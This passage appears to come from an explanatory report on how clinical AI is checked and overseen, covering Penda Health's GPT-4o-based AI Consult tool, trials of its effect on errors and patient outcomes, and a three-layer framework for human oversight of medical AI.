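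Training the same network again from a different random start won't necessarily help, as the 50 identical sets of chest X-ray diagnoses in the deferral experiment showed. A second model is more likely to catch errors if it learned from other hospitals' patients, or from biopsy results instead of radiologists' opinions. Different inputs, such as a blood test instead of a scan, may help even more.

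The maker can measure the overlap by running both models on stored cases with reference diagnoses and calculating the share of the first model's errors that the second catches. In the table, the two pairs have the same individual accuracies, but the second model catches 95% of the first model's errors in one pair and 50% in the other. The trial described earlier of language-model ratings for ChatGPT's recommendations had encouraging results, but it tested planted errors, which a second model may find easier to spot than errors it would have made itself.

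### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual roles by having the clinician make the decision and a program called AI Consult look for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to analyse each part of the record as the clinician completes it, then returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers optional advice. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they may keep their original decision.

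This arrangement avoids two of the problems with reviewing a network. Clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's, and they have to spend time on its output only when it flags a possible serious mistake.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Engineers moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the record, and later cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda considered speed so important that it preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason for longer.

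#### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians graded the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

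In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose warnings were hidden. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. After that, far more warnings led to changes. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning also fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes.

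OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When its GPT-4.1 model graded the visits in place of physicians, the measured improvement was larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. GPT-4.1 may give higher grades to the kind of note that GPT-4o encourages, or it may grade more consistently than 108 different physicians. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

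#### No clear effect on patients

In the dispute over the clinician in the loop, Ranji cited a later randomised trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

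Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes more highly. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

Experts also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Failing to follow appropriate advice is the same problem as overriding a network's correct flags.

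These averages could also obscure rare cases in which AI Consult helps catch an important problem. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician credits the tool with helping her notice a child's heart problem, which a specialist confirmed. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

The Nigerian study used a similar arrangement, but its results are less encouraging. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions away from the on-site physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. More preparation went into Penda's program, including examples of which mistakes deserved a red warning, so it may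 have given better advice. But the favourable results in Kenya came from reading notes, and in Nigeria reading notes also showed an improvement that the physicians who examined the patients didn't see.

Software that reads the notes can't detect a symptom the clinician failed to record. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had found, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

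### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

A hospital that uses several of these checks has to decide who responds to each one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing oversight into at least three layers:

- In real-time oversight, someone can change or stop a single output before it does harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is an example.
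- In systemic oversight, someone follows the results over many cases and can have the system retrained, or change how staff use it.
- In compliance oversight, someone enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might, for instance, demand retraining after reports from patients.

The first two layers correspond roughly to the problems of checking one recommendation and verifying a system that changes. The physician who approves g-AMIE's messages works in the real-time layer, even if the review happens hours after the interview, because the patient hasn't yet received the advice. Control charts and reviews of past cases belong to the systemic layer.

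The framework also covers how information passes between layers. A radiologist who overrides a false flag for bleeding on a head scan protects one patient. If the radiologist also reports the error, a clinical safety officer may notice that similar errors keep occurring in one group of patients. A governance committee can then restrict the software to other groups, and the clinical lead can inform the maker. One person may have more than one of these roles.

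Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, but they haven't yet shown that using their framework does either. They tried it by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, automated insulin delivery and hiring. In the hiring case, they found that two people officially responsible for oversight might each leave the work to the other. The same could happen in a hospital that adds a second model and an audit to the radiologist's review, if everyone assumes another check will catch the error.
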